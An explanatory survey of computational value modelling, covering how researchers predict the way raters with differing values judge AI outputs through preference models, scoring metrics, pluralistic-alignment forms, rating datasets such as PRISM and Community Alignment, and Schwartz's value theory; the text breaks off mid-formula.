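# Computational value modelling: predicting how people with different values judge AI outputs

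## What it means to predict a value judgement

Computational value modelling means predicting how people with different values, called raters, will judge the same text. The text is usually an AI system's answer, though some earlier work dealt with offensive comments on websites. A value judgement is a rating or choice that depends on what the rater considers important, so two informed raters can disagree without either being mistaken. A value model takes an output and some information about a rater or group, and predicts their judgement. Such predictions are of practical interest to AI developers, who already train chatbots on human ratings and usually apply one averaged standard to everybody.

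Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, give the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." One possible reply says the user's faith will bring strength. Another says that healing takes time and doesn't mention religion. Suppose three raters must pick the better reply. A churchgoer picks the religious one because she would look to faith for comfort herself. An atheist picks the secular one because he finds talk of faith hollow. A hospital chaplain, as devout as the churchgoer, also picks the secular one, because the user has not mentioned religion and he thinks it wrong to assume the user is religious. Learning more facts about grief would not make the three agree. The chaplain's choice is the hard one for a value model to predict, since a model given only the raters' religion would probably get it wrong.

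Real raters divide in much the same way. For the same study, the polling firm YouGov recruited 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each participant saw 20 everyday prompts with four replies apiece. The researchers chose three of the replies by hand, one at each end of a value dimension (traditional against secular, for instance) and one in between. The fourth was the default output of a Llama model from Meta. In all five countries a substantial share of people leaned towards each end, and the differences within countries were much larger than those between them. The main analysis leaves out every choice of the default reply, which Americans picked 61% of the time and Indians 35%. When those choices are included, the results tilt towards one end on one of the two dimensions, but the traditional–secular split stays balanced.

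### Values, preferences and judgements

A value is something a person holds important across many situations, such as piety or respect for other people's privacy. A preference ranks one thing above another, as when a chaplain prefers a secular reply to a religious one. A judgement is what the person records, such as a click or a number on a scale. Datasets contain only judgements, so researchers have to infer preferences from judgements and values from preferences, and either inference can be wrong.

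Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard method of tuning a chatbot on raters' choices. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on sixty years of survey research to argue that a rater may have no attitude and answer only because an answer is required, or may form a preference on the spot from whatever seems salient. Raters may also read the question differently. One may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third actionable. Repeating the question will not expose this problem, because each rater can answer consistently. If raters differ in values, a developer might personalise the system, but if they differ in how they read "helpful", the developer should rewrite the question.

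In two datasets of ratings, removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The resulting verdicts are not necessarily better, since removing raters may also change whose values the sample represents.

The second step, inferring values from preferences, is no more reliable. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several annotators had compared the same pairs of chatbot replies. Annotators diverged on about 39% of pairs in one and 24% in the other, excluding pairs where no one had more than a slight preference. Much of the divergence concerned style. Length played a part in 38% and 44% of the disagreements analysed, while disagreement over whether to refuse a request on safety grounds accounted for 16% in one dataset and none in the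 other. Most of the disagreements were not annotator errors, but a model that predicts who likes long answers has learned about taste, and it would be a stretch to call that a model of values. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences leave out the content of people's values, and that a single utility scale cannot represent values that can't be compared with one another.

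In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and scored each against a list of questions. They found that 90% of the papers treat values as measurable, but 79% neither define nor describe values, 82% use preferences as a stand-in for them, and 91% do not identify the people whose values the system should follow.

The reviewers started from four heavily cited papers, three of them about training on human feedback. They collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these four and kept the 94 that focused on values, so their sample was bound to be rich in preference data. They report agreeing with one another around 85% of the time on average, but the fifteen rows of their table average about 70%. They agreed 85.5% of the time on whether a paper works with preferences or principles, 75.1% on whether it defines value, and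 51% on whether it treats values as fixed or changing. The finding about preferences, which readers of the training literature would expect, therefore looks more reliable than the exact share of papers without a definition.

### The prediction task

Write x for an output together with its prompt, r for a rater and y for a rating. A value model estimates

P(y | x, r),

the probability that this rater gives this output that rating. Nobody can feed a whole person into a computer, however, so the model works from a rater representation, g(r), and in practice estimates P(y | x, g(r)). Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, set the problem up this way and compare several representations: demographic facts, a sample of the rater's earlier ratings, and a written value profile, which is a short description of the person's values that a language model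 infers from those ratings. They also include the empty representation. With no information about the rater, the best available prediction is the average over all of them.

One of their items is the question of whether choosing not to get a vaccine is moral, immoral or dependent on context. Their model assigns a 92% probability to "moral" given a profile that stresses individual liberty, and 94% to "immoral" given one that puts the collective good above individual needs. Because the item is the same in both cases, the whole change in the prediction comes from g(r).

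There are two reasons to predict a probability instead of a verdict. First, a representation of a person always leaves things out. "Christian, attends services weekly" fits both an ordinary churchgoer and a chaplain, who may judge the same output differently, so a model with only that description should predict a less extreme probability. Second, people are inconsistent, and the same rater may answer differently next month.

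A value model may aim at the rating of an individual, at the typical rating of a group, or at the distribution of ratings over a population. A group's typical rating is easy to estimate when the group has many members in the data, but it hides disagreement inside the group and can turn into a stereotype. A population distribution keeps the disagreement without showing who disagrees or why, and estimating it directly takes many ratings of the same item. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues favour individual prediction, partly because it does not require raters to have seen the same items and partly because individual predictions add up to the rest:

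P(y | x) = Σ w(r) · P(y | x, r),

where w(r) is the share of the population that rater r stands for. Suppose a model gives the churchgoer a probability of 0.9 of picking the religious reply, the atheist 0.2 and the chaplain 0.3. If each stands for a third of some population, the predicted share for the religious reply is (0.9 + 0.2 + 0.3) / 3, or about 47%.

The expected number of people who choose an answer is the sum of each person's probability of choosing it. If a thousand people each have a 60% chance of choosing A, the expected count for A is 600. Counting each person's most likely answer would wrongly give 1,000.

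The same formula works with groups instead of individuals, as long as the groups do not overlap and together cover everyone. However, the overall result does not determine the result for each group. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two groups of equal size, in which 80% of one and 20% of the other choose option A. A model that swaps the two percentages still predicts 50% overall, so its total variation distance (a standard measure of the gap between two distributions) is zero for the population but 0.6 for each group.

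### Preference pairs and the single-rater assumption

Much of the data on AI outputs consists of preference pairs: two replies to one prompt, with a record of the one the rater preferred. The usual model for them, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, gives each reply a score s and turns the difference between scores into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

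If reply A scores 1.2 and reply B scores 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the probability that a rater prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−0.8)), or about 0.69. Equal scores give 0.5. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding ten points to both scores doesn't change it. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible.

A reward model produces such scores, which developers use to train AI models or select their outputs. In a personalised reward model, the score depends on both the reply and the rater, s(x, r). In an ordinary, shared reward model, it depends only on the reply, s(x). The shared model is the special case in which every rater has the same representation, as though one person had made all the choices. Suppose that a third of people prefer the religious reply to the grieving user. A shared model's best prediction is a probability of 0.33 for everyone,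 which means the religious reply scores 0.69 lower than the secular one. A chatbot tuned only to maximise that score would always give the secular reply, even to the churchgoer.

A figure of 0.33 at least shows that opinion is split, but real reward models often lose even that information. Developers commonly reduce the labels for each pair of replies to the majority choice before training, so a two-to-one split looks the same in the data as a unanimous verdict. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry models on such labels, the models favoured one reply about as strongly when annotators disagreed as when they agreed. Training on every annotator's label separately made the predictions less extreme overall but did not solve the problem.

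### Scoring a prediction

Three measures recur throughout the field. Researchers apply all of them to held-out judgements, which are kept out of the training data, because a model can memorise the judgements it has seen.

Held-out accuracy is the share of these judgements for which the model's likeliest answer was the right one. Log loss also takes confidence into account. For each judgement it is −ln(p), where p is the probability that the model gave to what the rater actually did, and the usual figure is the average over judgements. Lower is better, and a coin flip between two replies scores 0.69. Here are the scores for the three raters, with the Bradley-Terry score differences that produce the probabilities used above:

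| Rater | Score difference, religious minus secular | Probability of choosing the religious reply | Actual choice | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Churchgoer | 2.20 | 0.90 | religious | 0.11 |
| Atheist | −1.40 | 0.20 | secular | 0.22 |
| Chaplain | −0.85 | 0.30 | secular | 0.36 |

The personalised model predicts all three judgements correctly, with an average log loss of 0.23. The shared model, which assigns every rater a probability of 0.33, predicts two correctly, with an average log loss of 0.64. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues measure how useful a representation of a rater is by this kind of drop in held-out loss, from a model without rater information to a model with it.

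Accuracy alone can mislead because it ignores how confident a model is. Suppose two models each predict three out of four judgements correctly, but one is always 70% confident and the other always 99% confident. The first has an average log loss of 0.57. The second averages 1.16, which is worse than assigning 50% to every answer, because a single mistake made with 99% confidence has a log loss of 4.6.

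A model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability actually occur. Calibration matters whenever someone intends to add up the model's predictions or act on its probabilities. But it isn't evidence that the model can predict how individuals differ. The shared model in the example is perfectly calibrated if a third of people prefer the religious reply, even though it can't identify which people do.

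### From noise to be averaged away to something to model

The single-rater assumption predates chatbots. Machine-learning developers have long paid several annotators to label each example, treated the majority label as correct and dismissed the others as errors. This is sensible for questions such as whether a photograph contains a dog. In 2015, Lora Aroyo and Chris Welty criticised the practice in *Truth Is a Lie*, which lists seven "myths" of human annotation. Later researchers cite the article for the point that annotators can disagree legitimately.

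In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) applied this point in a working system for detecting toxic comments. They report that a classifier for this task scores 0.95 against majority labels, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, but only 0.73 when the test properly counts the labels of people outside the majority. Keeping every label in the training data is not enough to fix this, because a model with a single output still reduces its error most by matching the largest group's judgements.

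Their system predicts how each individual annotator in the dataset would rate a new comment. The person deploying it then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws juries of annotators who fit the description, averages the predicted ratings within each jury, and reports the median of those averages.

The individual predictions had a mean absolute error of 0.62 rating points, against 1.05 for a conventional model that gives everyone the same answer. Predicting individuals also reduced the error on the conventional task of matching the aggregate label, from 0.41 to 0.27. When 18 moderators of online communities composed their own juries, the proportion of non-White jurors was 2.9 times that in the dataset, and the verdict changed on 14% of comments. The sample is small and a changed verdict is not necessarily a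 better one, but the changes show that the choice of raters affects outcomes, including when a developer makes that choice by default.

### Three forms of pluralistic alignment

A developer who can predict that people will disagree still has to decide what an AI system should do about it. Pluralistic alignment aims to make AI systems reflect real differences in people's values instead of one averaged standard. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms, which Wu and Bodhwani illustrate with the question "Should the city expand car-free streets?"

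Overton pluralism means covering the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that a public finds acceptable at a given time. Asked about car-free streets, the system would set out the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for leaving access as it is. Somebody has to decide which views count as reasonable, and a careless decision produces false balance.

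Steerable pluralism means following a stated perspective faithfully. If a system is told to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should reason from that priority throughout its answer. A change in the answer is not enough to show that it has done so, because the system may only be applying a stereotype of the group named in the prompt. Developers must also choose which perspectives to allow.

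Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a population does. If 50% of residents want broad expansion, 30% want exemptions and 20% want no change, the system should give those answers in those proportions. This is useful for simulating a survey. It is much less attractive in a chatbot that gives advice, since a common opinion can be harmful. It also requires choosing which population to match.

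A value model's predictions for one rater can guide steering, and a weighted sum of its predictions across raters estimates the distribution of judgements. For Overton pluralism, the model can at most indicate which views have support, not whether they are reasonable. Overton pluralism is also the least studied of the three forms in Wu and Bodhwani's classification of the literature, with only 4 of the 38 entries, compared with 18 for distributional pluralism and 16 for steerable pluralism.

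Researchers disagree about how to classify personalisation, the tailoring of answers to a single user. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) counts it as steerable pluralism in which the system follows the user's own values. Wu and Bodhwani treat it as a neighbouring problem. They argue that predicting one person well does not show that a system represents a population, and that matching a population does not guarantee a suitable answer for anyone in it. Their warning seems right, and it matters more than the label. In the invented example, the personalised model predicted all three raters' judgements correctly, yet its predictions together gave 47% support for the religious reply when the true share was a third. The shared model got that share exactly right but predicted the churchgoer's judgement wrongly.

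## Datasets that record who judged what

Developers can train a shared reward model on anonymous choices, but to model individuals they need to know which choices came from the same person. Much of the public preference data lacks that information. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a widely used example, contains about 169,000 comparisons. According to Zhang and colleagues, who ran the five-country chatbot survey, 115 annotators made the comparisons, with 28 making most of them, but the public data does not record who made each one.

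A dataset first needs an identifier for each rater, which can be an arbitrary code. The identifier is of little use unless each rater has made several judgements, because someone who once picked a religious reply may be religious or may just have liked the shorter answer. In one public sample from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two unnamed models, 13,383 people contributed 33,000 conversations, or about 2.5 each. Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, kept users with at least five preference pairs, then questions on which tastes might differ, then pairs of replies that divided five AI judges. This left only 131 users. The same filters left 723 of the 1,500 people in PRISM, a dataset of rated chatbot conversations.

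Some items also need many raters. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, so differences in their ratings may reflect differences in topic, as Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) point out in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. If men ask about aliens more often than women do, and GPT-4 handles that topic poorly, men will give GPT-4 lower ratings even if their tastes are identical. Having everyone judge the same replies rules out this explanation.

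Information about raters matters most for people who have not yet rated anything, because their representation g(r) can contain only facts such as age and religion, questionnaire answers, or their own account of what they value.

Ideally, some people would also judge the same item twice, because a rater's own consistency limits how well a model can be expected to predict their judgments. Such repeats are rare. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one annotator rated some images again after six months, and the two sets of ratings agreed moderately (a weighted kappa of 0.54, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). PRISM has a few accidental repeats, including one found by Ghafouri and colleagues in which the same person scored an item both 63 and 85.

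### AI outputs, other texts and survey answers

PRISM, Community Alignment and DICES all contain judgements of AI outputs. The conversations in *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) come from people who tried to provoke a chatbot into saying something unsafe. Raters answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" to questions about harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political controversy and endorsements. In one part of the dataset, 123 raters in the United States each judged all 350 conversations. In the other, 173 raters in the United States and India divided 990 conversations among themselves, and each conversation received 60 to 70 ratings, compared with the three to five that are usual in such work.

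This makes DICES unusually good for studying disagreement over a single item, although it covers only safety and has little information about raters beyond basic demographics. The researchers excluded 19 of the 123 raters for signs of poor work, such as working suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. Most of the 19 were probably careless, but a rater who sincerely found nothing unsafe would also have given every conversation the same label.

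Kumar, Kelley and colleagues (2021), in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, asked 17,280 US residents to rate the toxicity of comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan on a five-point scale. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and also asked about their demographics, attitudes to online filtering and experience of harassment. With other factors held constant, the odds of rating a comment as toxic were 1.64 times as high for LGBTQ+ participants as for others.

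Participants disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments, but that figure does not describe ordinary online discussion, because the researchers favoured comments of the kind that had divided raters in a pilot. They also chose the word "toxic" because people in another pilot read it more broadly than "hateful" or "offensive", so some of the disagreement may be about what the word means.

OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA contain answers to opinion surveys, not judgments of texts. As Wu and Bodhwani describe them, OpinionQA supports comparisons between demographic groups, while GlobalOpinionQA reports the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer. Both are useful for testing predictions about groups, but national shares cannot show whether a model has learned anything about an individual.

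It is also unclear how well people's survey answers predict their judgements of AI outputs. The two value dimensions in the five-country study come from the World Values Survey, where they account for much of the difference between cultures. But the five countries did not differ along these dimensions when people chose between chatbot replies. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because the survey questions are about topics like God, abortion and national pride, whereas their prompts were about things like travel plans and wedding toasts.

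| Dataset | What people judged | People | Judgements per person | People per item | Information about people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Chatbot replies to their own prompts | 1,500, born in 75 countries | Median of 6 conversations | 1 | Demographics, stated preferences, self-written values |
| Community Alignment | Chatbot replies to set prompts and their own | 3,603 in 5 countries | Median of 26 conversations | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts | Demographics, politics, reasons for many choices |
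| DICES-350 | Safety of 350 chatbot conversations | 123 in the US, 104 after checks | 350 conversations | All of them | Gender, ethnicity, age |
| DICES-990 | Safety of 990 chatbot conversations | 173 in the US and India | A subset | 60–70 | Country and basic demographics |
| Kumar and colleagues | Toxicity of 107,620 social media comments | 17,280 in the US | 20 comments per survey | 5 | Demographics, attitudes, experience of harassment |
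| OpinionQA | Survey questions | US survey respondents | Mostly used for groups | Survey samples | Demographic group |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Survey questions | Survey respondents in many countries | National shares only | Survey samples | Country |

### PRISM, step by step

Kirk and colleagues recruited 1,500 English speakers in late 2023 through Prolific, a platform for paid research participants. For the United Kingdom and the United States they sought samples that matched the census on age, ethnicity and gender, with at least 300 people in each. They ran 33 more national studies, with quotas that gave the world's regions similar weight. The task took 70 minutes on average and paid £9 an hour.

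Participants began with a survey in which they wrote instructions for an ideal AI model, described their own values in a few sentences and used sliders to rate how much various qualities mattered to them. Most people wanted factual, fluent and helpful answers, with average ratings between 86 and 89 out of 100. They were much more divided on whether an AI should be aligned with their values, with ratings spread widely around an average of 54.

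Each participant was then asked to hold six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four models from a pool of 21 answered the opening prompt. The participant rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software stored the rating as a hidden number from 1 to 100. The highest-rated model then continued the conversation, giving two alternative replies per turn. The researchers told all the models to stay within 50 words so that length would not decide the ratings. At the end, participants rated the winning model on specific qualities, indicated why they had chosen it and wrote a comment on the conversation.

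The public PRISM dataset has 8,011 conversations and 68,371 scored replies, and a pseudonymous code links each score to the rater's survey answers. The numerical scores show how strongly someone preferred a reply, but they are harder to compare between people, since a 70 from a harsh rater may mean the same as a 90 from a generous one. Ryan and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing only replies that the same person rated in the same turn, and they drop pairs that differ by less than 10%. Four replies can give six pairs, but those pairs come from only four ratings, so the 16,705 pairs in their version of PRISM hold less independent evidence than 16,705 separate comparisons would.

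The qualities that people called important in the survey correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a model in the conversations, so a value model that receives only the survey answers has weak evidence about those reasons. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the conversation, the models or the design of the task may have interfered.

PRISM has one rater per prompt by design, but some participants asked the same thing. In one cluster, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists. Kirk and colleagues report that preferences still differed when the question was the same. The comparison is approximate because each person would usually have seen different replies.

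### Choosing from what is on offer

A rater can choose only among the replies on the screen, and using twenty-one models doesn't guarantee that those replies vary. If all four replies to a grieving user are secular, a churchgoer will pick the warmest or the shortest, and may well make the same choice as an atheist.

The Bradley-Terry model shows why extra data of this kind would not help. Suppose rater r's score for a reply is a_r · v + t. Here v is 1 for a religious reply and 0 for a secular one, a_r is how much this rater wants religious content, and t covers everything else, such as warmth. The difference in scores, which sets the probability of choosing A over B, is then:

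s_A − s_B = a_r(v_A − v_B) + (t_A − t_B).

When both replies are secular, v_A and v_B are equal, so the first term is zero. The model then predicts the same choice for the churchgoer and the atheist, even if their values of a_r are 2 and −2. This means a_r can't be estimated from such comparisons, however many there are.

Zhang and colleagues tested how common this situation is by giving the prompts from their survey to 21 language models. GPT-4o then placed each reply on the two scales that the researchers had used for people. One was the traditional–secular scale, and the other runs from "survival" values, which stress economic and physical security, to "self-expression" values, which stress personal autonomy and tolerance. Almost all the English replies fell at the secular, self-expressive end. To measure coverage, the researchers took the lowest model score on each scale and found that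 only 41% of people scored at least that high on both.

The 41% would probably be higher if the human scores included choices of the default Llama reply, which was usually secular or self-expressive. The judge also agreed with the researchers' own labels in only 80% to 91% of cases. The result therefore doesn't mean that 59% of people disliked what the models wrote.

A second measurement, which does not depend on the human scores, supports the same conclusion. Averaged across models, a set of four separate replies to a prompt included at least one expressing traditional values only 15% of the time, and at least one expressing survival values 30% of the time. Raising the temperature, which makes word choice more random, did not reliably help, since a model can reword a secular condolence in many ways without changing the values it expresses.

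The remedy is to make the candidate replies deliberately different. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because having one kind of reply in a set makes another of the same kind less likely. They ask a single model to write four replies at once that represent diverse values. Traditional replies then appeared in 60% of sets and survival replies in 53%. A rater who saw six sets would meet a traditional reply three or four times, compared with about once at the old rate.

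To find out whether this improves training, the researchers took the opening prompts from PRISM and prepared three versions of the replies:

- four separate replies from one Llama model
- the original replies from 21 models
- four deliberately different replies from the same Llama model

In every set, an AI judge chose the reply closest to a given value, such as traditionalism. The researchers then used these choices to train or prompt models. They measured how often the judge found the adapted model's answers closer to that value than the original model's, where 50% means no change.

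For traditional values, training the larger of two Llama models directly on preferred and rejected replies gave 50% with the first version, 53% with the second and 82% with the third. The deliberately different replies gave the best result in 31 of the 32 combinations of four values, four methods and two models. The exception was an attempt to steer the smaller model towards survival values by prompting alone.

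An artificial rater made all of these choices, following a single value every time. The experiment therefore shows that contrasting replies are needed to learn such a preference, but not that they are enough with real people, who also care about tone and accuracy. The contrasts also depend on how Llama portrays diverse values. If its religious reply reads like a caricature, a devout rater may reject it, and she will then look secular in the data.

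### Community Alignment, step by step

Zhang and colleagues used this method to build Community Alignment. A data-labelling company recruited 3,603 people in two waves in 2025: 1,192 in India, 703 in Brazil, 672 in the United States, 531 in Italy and 505 in France. Pay ranged from $28 to $90 an hour, depending on country and education. Annotators first completed ten training tasks, some of which were attention tests where only one reply was relevant to the prompt. The researchers removed more than 350 people who repeatedly failed quality checks.

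Annotators started with prompts the researchers had prepared, then wrote their own. Each conversation lasted two to four turns, and in each turn they chose the best of four replies. In the first turn, one reply was Llama's default and the other three were deliberately different. In later turns, all four were. The researchers told them to rely only on their own opinion and ignore what the company might want. For 44% of comparisons, annotators also explained their choice in writing, which gives researchers some way to tell whether someone preferred a reply because it reflected faith or because it was short.

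The public dataset contains 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them in languages other than English. The median annotator completed 26 conversations with 67 comparisons, compared with 6 conversations and 19 comparisons in PRISM. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts.

The researchers wrote Community Alignment's shared prompts with Llama's help and told it to avoid subjects including politics, health, hate speech, misinformation and human rights. Annotators could raise politics or religion in their own prompts, but those prompts do not have the same planned overlap between annotators. The dataset is therefore strongest on everyday requests and weaker on the subjects where values are most likely to clash.

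### Many items or many raters

A project that can collect 3,000 judgements could have 3 people judge each of 1,000 items, or 100 people judge each of 30. The first option covers more items, but it gives a very poor estimate of how people judge any one of them.

Suppose again that a third of the population prefers the religious reply to the grieving user. Three raters drawn at random will all choose the secular reply with probability (2/3)³, or 8/27, and all choose the religious one with probability (1/3)³, or 1/27. The item will therefore appear to have no disagreement a third of the time (9/27). The next table repeats the calculation for larger panels. Its last column gives the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), which is the typical error in the estimated share.

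| Raters | Chance that all agree | Chance that most choose the religious reply | Typical error in the religious share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 33% | 26% | 27 points |
| 5 | 14% | 21% | 21 points |
| 10 | 2% | 8% | 15 points |
| 100 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 5 points |

Agreement between pairs of raters behaves similarly. Two random members of this population agree 56% of the time. With three raters, the share of agreeing pairs on an item is either 100% or 33%, but it still averages 56% over many such items. A researcher with three raters per item can therefore estimate how much people disagree across a large dataset, but can't tell which items divide them. Keeping only the items with visible disagreement would wrongly discard a third of these divisive items, because all three raters happened to agree on them.

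Kumar and colleagues settled on five raters per comment after a pilot in which ten people rated each of 200 comments. The average of the first two ratings was within 10% of the ten-rating average for 37% of comments, and the average of the first five was that close for 78%. These figures probably overstate how reliable five ratings are, because the ten-rating average includes those five and is itself only a rough estimate of what a population thinks.

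Datasets from 2026 vary widely in how many people judged each item. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), all 100 annotators judged all 400 pairs of answers, each with an AI answer and a real one from an online platform. This is enough to estimate opinion on each pair to within a few points, but only for 400 pairs. For *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026), 21 evaluators each made 100 judgements of helpfulness across 700 conversations, and the researchers repeated the design for harmlessness. This gives a good basis for modelling each evaluator, but an average of only three judgements per conversation. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) used ten annotators per scenario from a pool of 550. They chose the preferable of two actions, or neither, so the dataset records judgements of conduct rather than of finished AI answers.

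Even in large panels, Wu and Bodhwani warn, finer groups may rest on far fewer respondents. DICES-350 has 104 usable raters per conversation, but only 21 of them are Asian. If a third of such a group considered a conversation unsafe, the typical error in the estimate would be about 10 points. The DICES researchers planned for twelve combinations of age and ethnicity, which average fewer than eight people each, with a typical error of around 17 points.

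Which design is better depends on whether the model should predict how a population divides over an item or how an individual judges items. Some overlap is useful even for predicting individuals, because researchers can tell directly whether a person departed from the average only if other people rated the same item. A shared core of prompts alongside a larger set of personal ones, as in Community Alignment, seems a sensible compromise.

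### People and languages with little data

All these datasets lean towards people who are easy to recruit online. PRISM's participants come from many countries, but they are disproportionately White, Western and educated, and all speak English. Kumar and colleagues sampled only US residents, 71% of whom identified as White and non-Hispanic. DICES covers only the US and India.

Community Alignment has much better language coverage, with French, Italian, Portuguese and Hindi as well as English. But all annotators had to know some English, because the instructions were in English and the researchers wanted explanations they could check. This excludes many people in Brazil and India, and it makes less educated people harder to recruit. The Indian sample is 69% male, and only about 4% are aged 55 or over. Older annotators struggled with the software and sometimes needed help by video call. The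 researchers offer a subset of 2,215 people that roughly matches target figures for age, gender and ethnicity. They could not balance education, however, and they advise against treating the subset as fully representative.

Chinese, Arabic and Spanish are among the world's most widely spoken languages, but they are almost entirely absent from the rating datasets in the table. Translating English data may not fill the gap, because models' replies can change with the language of the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues prompted the 21 models in Hindi, some models' replies shifted towards traditional and survival values. The kinds of replies missing from a Hindi dataset might therefore differ from those missing from an English one.

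*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) introduces HUMAINE, an evaluation framework built around representative sampling, partly because a single overall score can hide disagreement between populations.

Such a score can hide worse results for some groups, as Kirk and colleagues found in an experiment with PRISM's American participants. They repeatedly drew 100 people, chose the model those people rated highest on average, and calculated how well it would suit everyone else. When all 100 were White, the chosen model appeared to suit the population as a whole better than one chosen by a representative sample of 100, but it suited non-White participants less well.

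## Describing people by scores on a fixed list of values

A new user hasn't rated anything yet, so a value model needs another source of information about what matters to them. One option is to ask every user the same questions. Psychologists already have questionnaires for this, and the systems described below mostly rely on the theory behind one of them, Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. The questionnaire gives each person a score for each value on a short list. A language model can then identify which of those values a text involves.

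### Nineteen values in a circle

Schwartz defines values as goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. In 1992 he proposed ten that he thought people in every society would recognise, among them tradition, achievement and benevolence. Twenty years later, Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues, in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, divided the same ground into 19 narrower values, which fall into four groups:

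| Group | Values |
|---|---|
| Openness to change | Independent thought, independent action, stimulation, hedonism |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, dominance, resources, face (protecting one's public image) |
| Conservation | Personal security, societal security, tradition, obeying rules, not upsetting others, humility |
| Self-transcendence | Caring, dependability, concern for all people, protecting nature, tolerance |

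The theory arranges these values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring for one's friends and being someone they can depend on, have similar motives. Conflicting values lie on opposite sides, with openness to change opposite conservation and self-enhancement opposite self-transcendence. A person can value both tradition and stimulation, but actions that serve one often get in the way of the other. Schwartz compares the circle to the continuum of colours, which has no natural boundaries. The number nineteen is therefore a matter of convenience, and some values (hedonism, face and humility) sit on the border between two groups.

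### From questionnaire to value scores

The revised Portrait Values Questionnaire describes 57 imaginary people, three for each value. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* quotes one of the descriptions: "It is important to her to care for nature." Respondents rate how similar each person is to them, from 1 (not at all like me) to 6 (very much like me). The raw score for each value is the average of its three ratings.

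Researchers then usually subtract each person's own average over all 57 answers:

u_v = (average answer for value v) − (average of all answers).

They do this because people use the scale differently. Suppose there are only three values, and one person scores 5 for tradition, 6 for tolerance and 4 for achievement, while another scores 3, 4 and 2. The first person's score for achievement is the same as the second's for tolerance, although achievement is the first person's lowest priority and tolerance is the second's highest. Centring the scores on each person's own average gives both people 0, +1 and −1. A positive score then means that a value matters more to the person than their values do on average.

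If the first person really does care more about all three values, centring removes that difference from the scores. Centred scores must also add up to zero, so one can't rise unless another falls. Some researchers criticise centring for reasons like these, and *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* repeats its tests with uncentred scores as a check.

### Labelling the values in a text

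Value scores describe the rater, but predicting the rater's judgement also requires a description of the text. The usual method is to give a language model a definition of each value and ask it to score the text on that value. The score can measure how strongly a user's request raises the value or how strongly an answer expresses it. For example, a request about a promotion raises the value of achievement, but an answer that advises turning the promotion down may express very little of it.

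Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026), in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, score requests on a coarse scale, with 1 if a value is central, 0.5 if it is partly involved and 0 if it is irrelevant. They score answers on the questionnaire's 1–6 scale. They instruct the labeller to ignore the names of values, because otherwise an answer that claimed to support benevolence could score high on it without recommending that anyone help anyone.

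Such ratings can be unstable. In *VALUEFLOW*, Kim, Hyeon and colleagues (2026) had several language models score the same texts from −10 (strongly opposes the value) to 10 (strongly supports it). The models often disagreed about whether a text supported or opposed the value, with a sign-flip rate of 48%. *VALUEFLOW* instead has a model rank texts against one another. To score a new answer, a model ranks it three times, each time among five texts whose positions are already known.

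A formula called the Plackett-Luce model turns the rankings into scores. It extends the Bradley-Terry model from pairs to longer lists by treating a ranking as a series of choices: first the top text from the whole set, then the next from those that remain. For texts A, B and C with scores a, b and c, the probability of the order A, B, C is

[e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c)] × [e^b / (e^b + e^c)].

With scores of 2, 1 and 0, this is 0.67 × 0.73, or about 0.49. The final scores are those that make the observed rankings most probable.

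Ranking cut the variance between models from 12.6 to 2.1 and the sign-flip rate to 29%. It also agreed better with human labels, ordering 84% of text pairs correctly, compared with 77% for direct ratings. However, a sign-flip rate of 29% is still high for a measurement.

### Combining scores and labels

Most of a person's values have nothing to do with any particular request. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore multiply each value's importance to the user, u, by its relevance to the request, r:

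s = u × r.

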